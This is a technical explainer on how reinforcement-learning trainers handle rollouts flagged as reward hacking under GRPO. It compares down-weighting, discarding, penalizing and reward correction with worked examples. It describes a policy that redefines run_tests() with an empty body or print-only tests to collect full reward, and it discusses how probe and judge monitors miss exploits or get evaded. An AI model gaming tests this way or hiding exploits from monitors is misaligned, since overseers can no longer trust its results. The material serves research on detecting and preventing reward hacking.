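# Down-weighting or discarding suspicious samples in reinforcement learning from feedback

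## What can be done with a rollout that looks suspicious?

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces answers to a prompt, a scorer gives each answer a number, and the training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers use it to make models that already write fluent text more helpful or better at mathematics and programming.

Reinforcement learning from feedback depends on a scorer that rates the model's answers. For matters of judgment, developers collect people's comparisons between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model then scores answers in people's place. For mathematics and code, developers can often use an automatic check, called a verifier, such as a suite of tests that runs the model's program. Both kinds of scorer make mistakes, and training amplifies whatever they reward, including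 what they reward by mistake. So developers add detectors that look for answers with undeserved scores, but someone still has to decide what the training algorithm does with the answers a detector flags.

### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over outputs. A rollout is one output sampled from that distribution, or one sequence of actions if the model is using tools. For each prompt, the policy generates several rollouts, and the reward model or verifier gives each one a reward. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus a baseline. The update raises the rollout's probability if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, with a stronger effect when the advantage is larger in magnitude.

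Where the baseline comes from is a design choice. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older algorithm, trains an extra model to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method that much of the research on suspicious rewards now uses, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and lets the group supply its own baseline:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

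Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, and the mean and standard deviation run over the group. Every token of the rollout gets the same Aᵢ. Leaving out some details, the update moves the policy's parameters θ in the direction

(1/G) Σ Aᵢ ∇θ log π(oᵢ | q)

where π(oᵢ | q) is the probability of rollout oᵢ given prompt q. There are two brakes on this. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a KL penalty (a measure of distance between two distributions) discourages the policy from drifting far from a reference model.

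*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) uses a programming environment that gives a reward of 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. Suppose the policy writes a group of four programs for one exercise. All compile and two pass, so the rewards are 3.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 2.0 and the standard deviation is 1.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

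*OR Else* (2026) points out that GRPO advantages depend on the convention used for the standard deviation. Dividing by G − 1 instead of G would change the figures here to ±0.87. If all four programs had passed, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the reward part of the update. Implementations set a small minimum for the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

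### How an exploit earns its reward

Now suppose one of the two passing programs doesn't solve the exercise. In Wong and colleagues' environment, the prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution. If the policy's answer defines its own run_tests(), that definition replaces the real one. A run_tests() whose body is only "pass" checks nothing and raises no error, so the program receives the full 3.5. Other versions print the test results without comparing them to anything, or include only incorrect tests that the wrong solution passes.

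This is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the reward or its checks without doing the intended task. A rollout that does this is an exploit, and any other rollout is honest, even if it fails the task. Both programs receive a reward of 3.5, so GRPO gives both an advantage of +1. It applies that advantage to every token, so it reinforces the lines that replace the tests as much as the rest of the program. The policy in these experiments was Qwen3-4B, a small open model that nobody had prompted or fine-tuned to cheat.

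### Detectors, thresholds and the gray zone

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that training data doesn't, in general, reveal exploits. A verifier that accepts every correct answer may accept only correct answers, or it may also accept some wrong ones. With the same prompts, verifier and starting policy, the full training record, including rollouts, rewards and gradients, has the same probability distribution in both cases. An alarm computed from that record alone therefore goes off equally often whether or not there are exploits to find. A useful detector needs information about correctness from another source.

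One signal that a rollout is suspicious can come from an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers inside the policy network while it processes the rollout. Wong and colleagues trained their main coding probe on datasets about deception and sycophancy that were unrelated to programming exercises. Another signal can come from a judge model, a second language model that reads the rollout and grades it. They gave their judge a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the run_tests() loophole, and it returned a whole number from 0 to 10.

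A third approach is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes ways to combine these scores into a cautious reward, such as taking the lowest score or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Disagreement measures uncertainty about the reward, which is not quite the same as evidence of an exploit.

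A probe or judge produces a suspicion score, a number for how likely the rollout is to be an exploit. To get a yes-or-no flag, the trainer picks a threshold and flags everything above it. Recall is the share of exploits that end up flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of honest rollouts that do. Lowering the threshold raises both. For the coding probe, Wong and colleagues measured:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate |
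|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.008 |
| 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.096 |
| 0.29 | 0.88 | 0.397 |

These thresholds were chosen to give false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on the probe's own validation data, but on programming exercises the 10% threshold gave a rate of about 40%.

Suppose a tenth of the rollouts in a batch of 256, the size used in the experiments, are exploits. At the rates above, the probe flags about 3 exploits and 2 honest rollouts with a threshold of 0.85, and about 23 exploits and 91 honest rollouts with a threshold of 0.29. Three quarters of all exploits and almost four in ten honest rollouts score between the two thresholds. In this batch, fewer than one in five of the rollouts in that range would be an exploit. This range, where exploits and honest rollouts are mixed, is the gray zone.

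Some rollouts are hard to classify because they solve the exercise but also overwrite run_tests(). They deserve the reward even though the behavior is unwanted, and Wong and colleagues put them in a separate category from reward hacking.

Also, a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of an exploit only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies.

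### Five treatments of the same group

The four programs from earlier are an honest solution, an exploit and two failed attempts. In this example, the detector gives the exploit a suspicion score of 0.7, high enough to flag it, and gives the others 0. For each rollout, sᵢ is the score, fᵢ is the flag (1 or 0), and cᵢ is the final multiplier on the rollout's gradient in the policy update. When a treatment changes the rewards, GRPO recomputes the advantages from the new ones, and cᵢ is the new advantage.

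| Treatment | Rule | Honest solution | Exploit | Each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | cᵢ = Aᵢ | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Down-weight | cᵢ = wᵢAᵢ, here with wᵢ = 1 − sᵢ | +1.00 | +0.30 | −1.00 |
| Discard | cᵢ = 0 if fᵢ = 1; the others form the group | +1.41 | 0 | −0.71 |
| Penalize | new reward = rᵢ − λfᵢ, here with λ = 3 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Correct the reward | new reward = (1 − sᵢ)rᵢ + 0.5sᵢ | +1.65 | −0.06 | −0.80 |

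Down-weighting shrinks the exploit's push, but a weight between 0 and 1 can't change its sign. The update still favors the exploit, only less.

Discarding the exploit stops its reward from reinforcing it. The table follows the version that Wong and colleagues call screening, which also excludes a flagged rollout from the group's mean and standard deviation. The other rollouts' advantages change because the honest solution is now the only success among three. The KL penalty still applies to the discarded rollout's tokens. A trainer could instead set the exploit's contribution to zero but still count its reward in the mean and standard deviation, which would leave the honest rollouts at +1 and −1.

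A penalty is the only treatment here that strongly discourages the exploit. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses the simplest form, a flat deduction whenever the detector flags hacking. Its effect depends on the size of the deduction, λ. At λ = 3, equal to the reward for passing, the exploit earns the same reward as an honest failure. At λ = 6, the exploit's advantage drops to −1.41. The failed attempts' advantage rises to 0, because their reward of 0.5 is now the group's average, so the update no longer discourages them.

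Reward correction estimates the reward the rollout probably deserved. If 0.7 really is the chance of an exploit, and an exploit should get only the 0.5 for compiling, the expected true reward is 0.3 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 1.4. That is a little below the new group mean, so the update barely changes the exploit's probability.

Correcting a reward and penalizing it can give the same result. Wong and colleagues also tried a progressive penalty, proportional to the suspicion score. With a full penalty of 3, it deducts 2.1 from the exploit's reward of 3.5, leaving 1.4, the same as the correction. The two methods differ when a suspicious program fails the tests: the progressive penalty still deducts something, while the correction leaves the reward at 0.5 because there was nothing undeserved to remove.

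Another kind of correction needs no score for the individual rollout, only the scorer's overall error rates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, take rewards of 0 or 1 and replace r by

(r − ρ⁺) / (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻)

where ρ⁺ is the rate at which the scorer accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ the rate at which it rejects right ones. If the rates are known and the errors are random, the corrected reward is right on average. Plain GRPO then undoes the work. With ρ⁺ = 0.2 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, rewards of 1 and 0 become 1.14 and −0.29, and after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation the four advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 again. Their remedy is to divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that error-free rewards would have had, or not to divide at all.

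Published methods don't always fit one row of the table. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), the suspicion score measures how strongly a rollout's internal representation points in a direction associated with shortcuts. If a rollout scores above average, the method subtracts an amount proportional to the excess from its advantage. Low scores earn no bonus. The effect resembles down-weighting, though the paper calls the deduction a penalty.

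Papers use the terms for discarding even more loosely. In Wong and colleagues, "screening" means removing single flagged rollouts. The survey in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) covers an algorithm that "filters" out whole groups because all their rewards are equal, a criterion unrelated to suspicion. It also covers work that "masks" responses cut off at the length limit, and work that "filters" the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning starts. When a paper reports that filtering helped, readers need to know whether it removed rollouts, groups or training examples, and whether the removed rewards still counted toward the baseline.

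### Why the reward may be undeserved

The same suspicious 3.5 can have different causes, and the sensible treatment changes with the cause.

The error in a suspicious rollout's reward may be random. Gupta and Joshi call an error random when, given the true reward, it doesn't depend on the prompt or the rollout. A probe or judge can't detect such an error from the text, and a penalty wouldn't discourage any consistent behavior. Keeping the rollout is often reasonable, because random errors weaken the average training signal without reversing it as long as the two error rates, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, sum to less than 1. Using the error rates to correct the rewards also suits this case. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated rates of 0.020 and 0.392 for one mathematics reward model, which leaves about 59% of the signal before any rescaling by the standard deviation.

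A suspicious rollout may also be unlike the data the reward model was trained on. The reward model learned from the outputs of an earlier model, and training moves the policy away from those outputs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this mismatch as the cause of over-optimization. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes a similar statistical argument that good predictions on the original data guarantee little on outputs that were rare or absent there. Because the reward for such a rollout could be too high, too low or correct, suitable responses include giving the rollout a smaller weight, using a more cautious reward or retraining the reward model. A flat penalty would penalize good new answers along with bad ones.

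The policy may instead have found an exploit. The scorer's error then depends on something the policy can produce at will, such as a function named run_tests(), and each rewarded use makes the next more likely. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a controlled study of verifier errors, found that the overall error rate does not reliably predict whether training slows down, stalls or collapses. Because there is a behavior to discourage, there is a case for discarding or penalizing the rollout, or for repairing the tests. A penalty risks teaching the policy to hide the exploit from the detector while continuing to use it.

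The causes of a suspicious rollout can overlap. If a reward model happens to score an odd answer too highly, that answer becomes an exploit once the policy learns to repeat it. No single detector catches every cause. Disagreement between reward models can indicate unfamiliar outputs, but it won't reveal an error that every model in the ensemble shares.

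## How does each treatment change what the policy learns?

The four-program example covers one update on one group. Training repeats that update hundreds of times, so small differences between treatments compound. The toy derivation below follows one prompt and three possible behaviors. It leaves out a lot, including some things that matter.

### Three behaviors and one growth rule

Suppose the policy solves the task honestly with probability 0.10, uses an exploit with probability 0.01 and fails with probability 0.89. Honest success and the exploit both earn a reward of 1, and failure earns 0. The mean reward is 0.11, so both kinds of success have an advantage of 0.89 and failure has −0.11. The toy model doesn't divide these advantages by the standard deviation of the reward; dividing would multiply them all by about 3.2. Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, also skips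 that division in real training.

Let p be a behavior's probability, A its advantage and w the weight the trainer gives it. In the toy model, the log-probability of behavior a grows at the rate

w_a A_a − Σ_b p_b w_b A_b

The first term is the push from the behavior's own rollouts. The sum is the average push across all behaviors, and subtracting it keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. A behavior therefore becomes more probable whenever its push is above average, even if that push is zero.

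This is the replicator equation, which biologists use to model competing types in a population. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects it to policy gradients, and *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related equation to study GRPO with noisy rewards.

If the trainer keeps the exploit at full weight, the average push is 0.10 × 0.89 + 0.01 × 0.89 − 0.89 × 0.11 = 0. The exploit's probability then grows at a rate of 0.89, as fast as that of honest success. At that rate it would multiply by about 2.4 in one unit of training time.

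With a weight of 0.5, the exploit's push is 0.445. The average push drops to −0.00445 because the weight removes some of the positive push. The exploit grows at a rate of 0.445 + 0.00445, or about 0.45.

If the trainer computes the advantages as usual and then sets the exploit's weight to zero, the exploit still grows at about 0.009. Its own push is zero, but the average push is 0.089 − 0.0979 = −0.0089, so the exploit's push is above average. The average is negative because the baseline of 0.11 includes the exploit's reward, which makes it slightly too high for the remaining rollouts, and their pushes no longer cancel.

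Removing the exploit before computing the baseline fixes this. The baseline becomes 0.10/0.99 ≈ 0.101, the remaining samples' effects on the exploit's probability cancel out, and the exploit's growth rate is exactly 0.

A penalty can make the exploit's rate negative. If the penalty cuts the exploit's reward from 1 to 0, the mean reward becomes 0.10 and the exploit's rate becomes −0.10, the same as for failure.

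The table also shows where the exploit's probability ends up if training continues under the same rule, with advantages recomputed as the policy changes.

| Treatment of the exploit | Growth rate at the start | Eventual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.89 | 9% |
| Weight its advantage by 0.5 | 0.45 | 3% |
| Correct its reward to 0.3 | 0.20 | 0% |
| Mask it after computing advantages | 0.009 | 1.02% |
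| Remove it before computing advantages | 0 | 1% |
| Penalize its reward down to 0 | −0.10 | 0% |
| Penalize its reward down to −1 | −1.09 | 0% |

### No pressure and negative pressure

When the trainer multiplies only the exploit's advantage A by a weight w, the exploit's growth rate simplifies to A(w + (1 − w)p), where p is the exploit's probability. If A is positive and w is between 0 and 1, this rate can't be negative, so down-weighting can't make the exploit shrink. A smaller weight slows the exploit's growth, and it also lowers the level at which the exploit settles because honest success takes up the available probability sooner.

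Discarding leaves the exploit's frequency roughly unchanged. Its share of successes falls from one in eleven to about one in a hundred as honest successes become more common, but the policy still has no reason to stop using it. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the pseudonymous blogger kalomaze writes, "Masking does not induce pressure. It is the absence of pressure." The post is criticizing DAPO, a GRPO variant that can mask overlong outputs, but the argument applies equally to exploits. For the same reason, discarding gives the policy no direct reward for disguising a flagged exploit as a worse-looking failure, though an exploit that gets past the detector still earns full reward.

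The effect of reward correction changes during training. With a suspicion score of 0.7, the corrected reward is 0.3, well above the starting average of about 0.10, so the update reinforces the exploit at first. Once the policy's average reward passes 0.3, the same correction starts to discourage it. A calibrated estimate should have this effect, because on a hard prompt a rollout with a 30% chance of being right is better than the policy's usual attempt. It may still surprise a trainer who expected correction to suppress suspicious rollouts from the start.

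These figures assume that the detector flags every exploit and nothing else. If it misses some exploits, discarding flagged samples amounts to down-weighting exploits on average. With the coding probe from Wong and colleagues at its middle threshold, masking flagged rollouts after computing advantages would give exploits an average weight of 0.49 and honest rollouts about 0.90. In the toy model, the exploit then grows at 0.44 and honest success at 0.81. Random misses are the favorable case because the policy can't learn to produce more of them.

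### Why a discarded exploit can still grow

The replicator rule is simpler than the rule for ordinary training. It describes natural gradient ascent, which measures each step by how much it changes the probabilities. Ordinary gradient ascent changes the logits, the raw scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) shows that the two rules look similar but differ, and Rad and colleagues derive both for GRPO.

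In the ordinary version, each behavior's logit changes at p times its replicator rate, so common behaviors move faster. Writing g for the replicator rate, the log-probability of behavior a now grows at

p_a g_a − Σ_b p_b² g_b

With the same starting probabilities, the exploit grows at 0.087 if the trainer keeps it and at 0.071 if the trainer removes it before computing the baseline, so removing it from the update cuts its growth by less than a fifth. These two numbers can be compared with each other but not directly with those in the table, which are in different units.

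The rest comes from failure. Failure is by far the most common behavior, so its logit falls fastest, and softmax spreads the freed probability over everything else. For a removed exploit, the growth rate works out to

p_H p_F (p_F − p_H) / (p_H + p_F)

where H is honest success and F is failure. It is positive exactly when failures are more common than honest successes. As the policy gets better at the task the sign flips, and the discarded exploit starts to lose probability without any penalty.

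Even a penalty can be too weak here. With its reward cut to 0, the exploit still grows at 0.069, and it begins to shrink only when the deduction reaches about 4.9. The penalty applies only when the policy samples the exploit, which at this stage happens once in a hundred rollouts.

*F-GRPO* (2026) finds the same coupling in its analysis of updates from sampled groups, where lowering the probability of sampled failures raises the probability of all other outputs, including unsampled ones. But a rare exploit gains little. In the toy calculation, it receives about 4% of the probability that failure loses, and honest success receives about 96%. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) proves a related result for single tokens, where probability removed from one dominant option goes mostly to the other dominant options.

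The effect also depends on treating failure as one behavior. If the same 0.89 probability is split among 89 different failures at 0.01 each, no single failure has a fast-falling logit, and the removed exploit shrinks slightly, at about −0.008. Real failures are probably somewhere in between, since they vary a lot in detail but share features such as a habitual wrong approach.

The gap between 0.087 and 0.071 is small. Similarly, *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that over a limited stretch of training, a wrong reward on a very improbable output hardly changes the outcome of policy gradient. But a one-prompt model leaves out generalization, which can make early exploits matter more. A function that replaces run_tests() can work on every exercise and collect updates from all of them, while an honest solution is mostly specific to its own problem.

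Moya and colleagues analyze the case where behaviors share a network's parameters. They split the growth of exploits relative to correct answers into two terms:

- Hack bias comes from rewarding the exploits themselves. For a given network state, it grows with the exploits' share of accepted answers.
- Correctness-to-hack leakage arises when the change that favors correct answers over rejected ones also favors exploits over correct answers. It can be positive or negative.

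According to their equation, discarding every exploit before computing the baseline removes the hack bias but not the leakage. For example, if honest solutions and exploits both tend to include a test function, rewarding the honest ones could make exploits more likely too. Hacking can therefore rise even when a perfect detector screens out every exploit.

Training a policy against exploits can also make correct answers less likely. Moya and colleagues lowered the probability of exploits that an audit had identified, and in a small neural policy this at first reduced correct answers along with the exploits. They then removed the part of the correction that lay along the reward gradient, so that it no longer changed how fast overall acceptance rose. After this change, exploits fell and correct answers rose. Their theory assumes that the audits cover all the exploits the policy produces, although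 the method also worked in experiments with partial audits.

### Weighting the reward or the advantage

"Down-weight by half" can mean halving the exploit's advantage or halving its reward. In the toy model, the starting rates are similar, at 0.45 and 0.40 respectively. They separate once the policy succeeds more than half the time, because the exploit's reward of 0.5 is then below average and the update discourages the exploit. Halving the advantage never discourages it, so halving the reward is closer to reward correction than to down-weighting as this report uses the term.

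The effect of weighting the reward also depends on where zero is. Suppose the trainer subtracts 1 from every reward, so that success earns 0 and failure earns −1. GRPO's advantages don't change, so halving the exploit's advantage has the same effect as before. But halving the exploit's reward now does nothing, because that reward is 0. Halving the reward of a suspicious failure raises it from −1 to −0.5, so the discount acts as a bonus.

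Wu and Tang (2026), in *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, tested two ways to change the reward. Their suspicion score is the same kind of shortcut measure as in *From Rebound to Remedy*, standardized within the group to give z. Rollouts with z at or below 0 keep their reward. For the others, the two rules are

additive: r′ = r − αz

multiplicative: r′ = r(1 − ασ(z))

where σ is the logistic function, which is above 0.5 whenever z is positive. In the main experiments α was 2. The multiplier in the second rule is then always negative, so what looks like a discount turns a positive reward into a negative one. For a program with reward 3.5 and z = 1, the additive rule gives 1.5 and the multiplicative rule about −1.6. An honest failure with the 0.5 for compiling sits between them. The multiplicative version reduced hacking more on both models that Wu and Tang trained. The sign change may be a large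 part of the reason, although the paper describes the method as attenuating the learning signal.

### Acting before or after normalization

Wu and Tang apply their change before GRPO normalizes the rewards, and argue that normalization would otherwise undo it. But in some groups, normalization undoes a change made before it. If both passing programs in the earlier group of four are exploits with a suspicion score of 0.7, multiplying their rewards by 0.3 lowers each to 1.05. Normalization then restores the advantages to +1, +1, −1 and −1, just as it undid El Mansouri and colleagues' correction.

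Applying the weight after normalization gives +0.3, +0.3, −1 and −1, so the reduction survives.

*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that group normalization keeps the direction of the centered rewards and removes their scale. In a group where every success is equally suspicious, a penalty therefore has an effect only if it is large enough to close or reverse the gap between successes and failures. Deducting 1 from both exploits leaves the advantages unchanged. Deducting 3 makes all four rewards equal and removes the signal. Deducting 6 reverses the advantages, to −1 for the exploits and +1 for the failures.

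Leaving out the standard deviation avoids the problem here too. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's advantages stay proportional to the gap between rewards. In the example above, they would shrink from ±1.5 to ±0.275.

Very large penalties can also distort what the policy learns from the other samples in the group. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a group of 16 rollouts, an enormous deduction for one exploit pushes that rollout's advantage toward −3.87 and every other rollout's toward +0.26. Honest successes and honest failures end up with nearly the same positive advantage, so the update stops distinguishing between them. Li and colleagues limit how far one reward can stand out before computing the scale used to normalize rewards.

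The effect of discarding a sample also depends on whether the trainer does it before or after normalizing rewards. Suppose a group of 16 has one exploit and one honest success, each with a reward of 1, and 14 failures with a reward of 0. If the trainer normalizes first and then masks the exploit, the honest success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has −0.38. The 15 remaining advantages sum to −2.65, so the update puts more total weight on making the failures less likely than on making the honest success more likely. If the trainer removes the exploit first, the honest success gets 3.74, each failure gets −0.27, and the advantages sum to zero.

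kalomaze criticizes DAPO's masking on this point, since the masked outputs still shape the baseline for the others. For exploits, removing flagged rollouts first, as Wong and colleagues do, seems the better default, because an undeserved reward has no business raising the bar for honest attempts.

### Groups that give no signal

Removing rollouts before computing advantages causes problems when few remain. If only one remains, its reward equals the group mean, so its advantage is zero. If two remain with different rewards, normalization gives them advantages of +1 and −1, however small the difference.

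Suppose the only success in a group of 16 is an exploit. Removing it before normalization leaves 15 identical failures and no reward signal. Masking it after normalization leaves 15 failures with an advantage of −0.26 each, so the update makes those attempts less likely without reinforcing a better one. In the toy model, about 15% of groups contain an exploit, and a fifth of those contain no honest success.

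Mistaken flags do more damage. Without any detector, 15.5% of groups of 16 would contain only failures and give no signal. At its lowest threshold, the coding probe wrongly flags about 40% of honest rollouts. If it flagged honest successes and failures at the same rate, screening would leave about 36% of groups without a signal. Wong and colleagues saw the same effect in training, where heavy screening sharply increased the number of groups with identical rewards and effectively shrank the batch.

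Screening also leaves groups of different sizes. *C-GRPO* (2026), which varies group size for other reasons, subtracts each group's own mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. A trainer who screens samples could do the same, so that a group with two remaining samples no longer gets advantages of ±1 for a trivial difference in reward. This wouldn't help a group whose remaining samples all have the same reward.

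### What happens to the KL term

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) points out that the KL term, the penalty for drifting from the original model, still produces a gradient when every advantage in the group is zero, so the policy can still change. The trainer has to decide whether to apply the KL term to discarded rollouts too.

Wong and colleagues keep the KL term on for discarded samples, so that the total KL loss stays comparable with runs that don't screen. The KL term is then the only direct pressure against a discarded exploit, and it makes the exploit less likely if it has become more common than it was in the original model. If the trainer drops the KL term along with the reward, the policy can drift on flagged outputs without any direct penalty.

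The push is weak at typical settings. Wong and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001. In the toy model's replicator rule, that would lower the growth rate of an exploit that had become ten times as common as in the original model by at most about 0.002. This could matter when the growth rate is close to zero, as it is after removal, but it is negligible against a rate of 0.89. The push also stops once the exploit is back at its original frequency, so it can't remove an exploit that the original model already used.

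### Suspicious failures

Down-weighting is usually discussed as a way to reduce undeserved rewards, but it also reduces penalties when a detector flags a failed rollout. If the trainer multiplies every flagged advantage by 0.3, a flagged failure's advantage goes from −1 to −0.3, so training discourages that behavior much less than it otherwise would.

Discarding suspicious samples can remove the penalty for failed exploits, which matters because exploits often fail before they work. In Wu and Tang's experiments, the policy could rewrite its own tests. At first it wrote tests that its own solutions couldn't pass, received little reward, and went back to honest attempts for a while. Later it started rewriting the tests again, this time with ones that only printed something and always passed. Negative advantages on the failed exploits probably caused the early return to honest attempts. Discarding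 every attempt to rewrite the tests would have removed those negative advantages.

In the toy model, we can treat all attempts to rewrite the tests as one behavior that earns 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, ignoring the small average-push term. With ordinary updates, the behavior becomes more likely if more than 11% of attempts succeed, because the mean reward is 0.11. Halving all its advantages leaves this threshold unchanged, but halving only the positive ones raises it to about 20%. If the trainer discards only the successful attempts, the behavior becomes less likely as long as some attempts fail. This needs no added penalty, but it stops working once the exploit succeeds every time, because no failed attempts remain to train on.

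*Delightful Policy Gradient under Distributed Friction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different kind of weight. A weight that depends only on an action's probability can't suppress rare failures without also suppressing rare successes. Separating the two requires the sign of the advantage. The aim is to suppress rare failures because pushing down on actions the policy rarely takes mostly adds noise.

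Whether to reduce the penalty on a suspicious low-scoring sample depends on why it is suspicious. When reward models disagree about an unfamiliar answer, a low score may be as wrong as a high one, so it makes sense to shrink both positive and negative advantages. A low reward is probably deserved when a detector has identified an attempt to tamper with the tests, so the trainer should usually leave the negative advantage at full strength.

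## What does learning from noisy labels teach about weighting, removal and correction?

People training image classifiers dealt with undeserved feedback long before anyone used reinforcement learning on language models. In supervised learning, a network learns from labeled inputs, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog", and some of the labels are wrong. The loss measures how badly the network's prediction fits the label, and training changes the network to reduce it. A trainer who suspects a label can remove the example, give it a smaller weight, or adjust the loss to account for likely label errors. These options correspond to discarding, down-weighting and reward correction in reinforcement learning.

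### Removing examples with a large loss

Deep networks tend to fit correct labels first and memorize wrong ones later. Early in training, an example with a large loss is therefore more likely to have a wrong label, and a trainer can drop it. This is small-loss selection. Its weakness is that a network that picks its own training examples can reinforce its own mistakes. Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, use two networks to weaken that loop:

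1. The two networks start from different random values and compute the loss of every example in the same batch.
2. Each network picks the examples with the smallest losses.
3. Each network updates on the examples that the other one picked.
4. At first they keep every example. Over the first ten passes through the data they drop more and more, until the share they drop equals the share of wrong labels.

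Han and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after deliberately corrupting some of the labels. Random errors could change a label to any other class, while paired errors always changed a given class to the same wrong one. The comparison included a loss correction that Giorgio Patrini and colleagues published in 2017. The figures are percentages of test pictures classified correctly.

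| Wrong labels | No treatment | Loss correction | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 76.3 | 84.6 | 82.3 |
| 50%, random | 48.9 | 59.8 | 74.0 |
| 45%, paired | 49.5 | 6.6 | 72.6 |

Correction was best when errors were random and fairly rare. With paired errors, it scored below the 10% expected from guessing. Han and colleagues blame the error rates it used, which came from a network trained on the mislabeled data.

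In old experiments on small networks, Co-teaching's accuracy depended heavily on how many examples it dropped. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 45% paired errors, it reached 88% accuracy when it dropped as many examples as there were wrong labels. Dropping 1.25 times that number raised accuracy to 98%, but dropping 1.5 times that number cut it to 69%.

A fixed drop rate can also remove the wrong examples. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses Co-teaching to distinguish real events in the night sky from artifacts. It notes that the standard method ranks the whole batch together, even if one class has most of the bad labels, and so may discard informative examples of real events.

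Small-loss selection, which keeps the samples with the lowest loss, would work badly on rollouts. A language model's loss on an output is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that output. The rule would therefore keep an exploit that the policy has already learned, because its loss is small, and drop a rare correct answer to a hard problem, because its loss is large. Using a second network transfers better, because a detector is most useful when its mistakes differ from the policy's.

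DivideMix, which Junnan Li, Richard Socher and Steven Hoi published in 2020, wastes less data. It fits two bell curves to the losses, one for the small losses and one for the large, and uses them to estimate the probability that each example's label is correct. If the probability is low, DivideMix discards the label but keeps the image, and two networks predict a new label for it.

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent is to keep the prompt and the rollout but replace the verdict. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) does something similar by correcting wrong answer keys during training. Its method relies on an effect similar to the memorization effect. Early in training, the policy improves about equally on prompts with right and wrong keys, and the two groups diverge only later.

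### Learning the weights from trusted examples

Instead of choosing weights by hand, a trainer can learn them from a small set of examples with reliable labels. In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2018), the method looks at each training example and asks whether learning from it would also reduce the loss on the trusted set. *Reimplementation of Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (2024) describes how to do this within a single training step. The method makes a trial update with adjustable weights, measures how the trusted loss responds to each weight, and then makes the real update with better weights. The result is

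wᵢ ∝ max(0, ∇L_trusted · ∇ℓᵢ)

where ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient of example i's loss and ∇L_trusted is the gradient of the loss on the trusted examples. If the products for three examples are 0.4, 0.2 and −0.3, the weights are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The third example would have made the network worse on the trusted set, so the method removes it for this step. It may get a positive weight again later.

*Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes a variant that learns a smooth function from an example's loss to its weight, instead of a separate weight for every example.

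For rollouts, the trusted set could be solutions that people have checked. These weights have the advantage of depending on what an update would do, whereas a suspicion score only describes the rollout. But the trusted set has to cover the relevant behavior. For example, reinforcing a fake run_tests() may have no measurable effect on a trusted set of algebra problems. Computing a separate gradient for each rollout also takes a lot of compute in a large model.

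Some evidence from language models suggests that soft weights can make use of a poor signal where removal can't. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the policy's most common answer to a question served as the answer key. The researchers added an outside tool to check the votes, though only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted were right. Weighting the votes by the tool's verdicts beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, while filtering votes by the same verdicts made results worse. The weights changed which answer counted as correct, so the result is only weak evidence about weighting the gradient of an exploit.

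### Can weights wear off?

A weight may matter less the longer training lasts. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many test pictures the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had almost disappeared. On average, 82% of 17 differently weighted networks agreed on a test picture, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting values.

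Flipping 5% of the labels didn't change the result. Removing some of the pictures of one class did make networks predict that class less often, even at the end of training.

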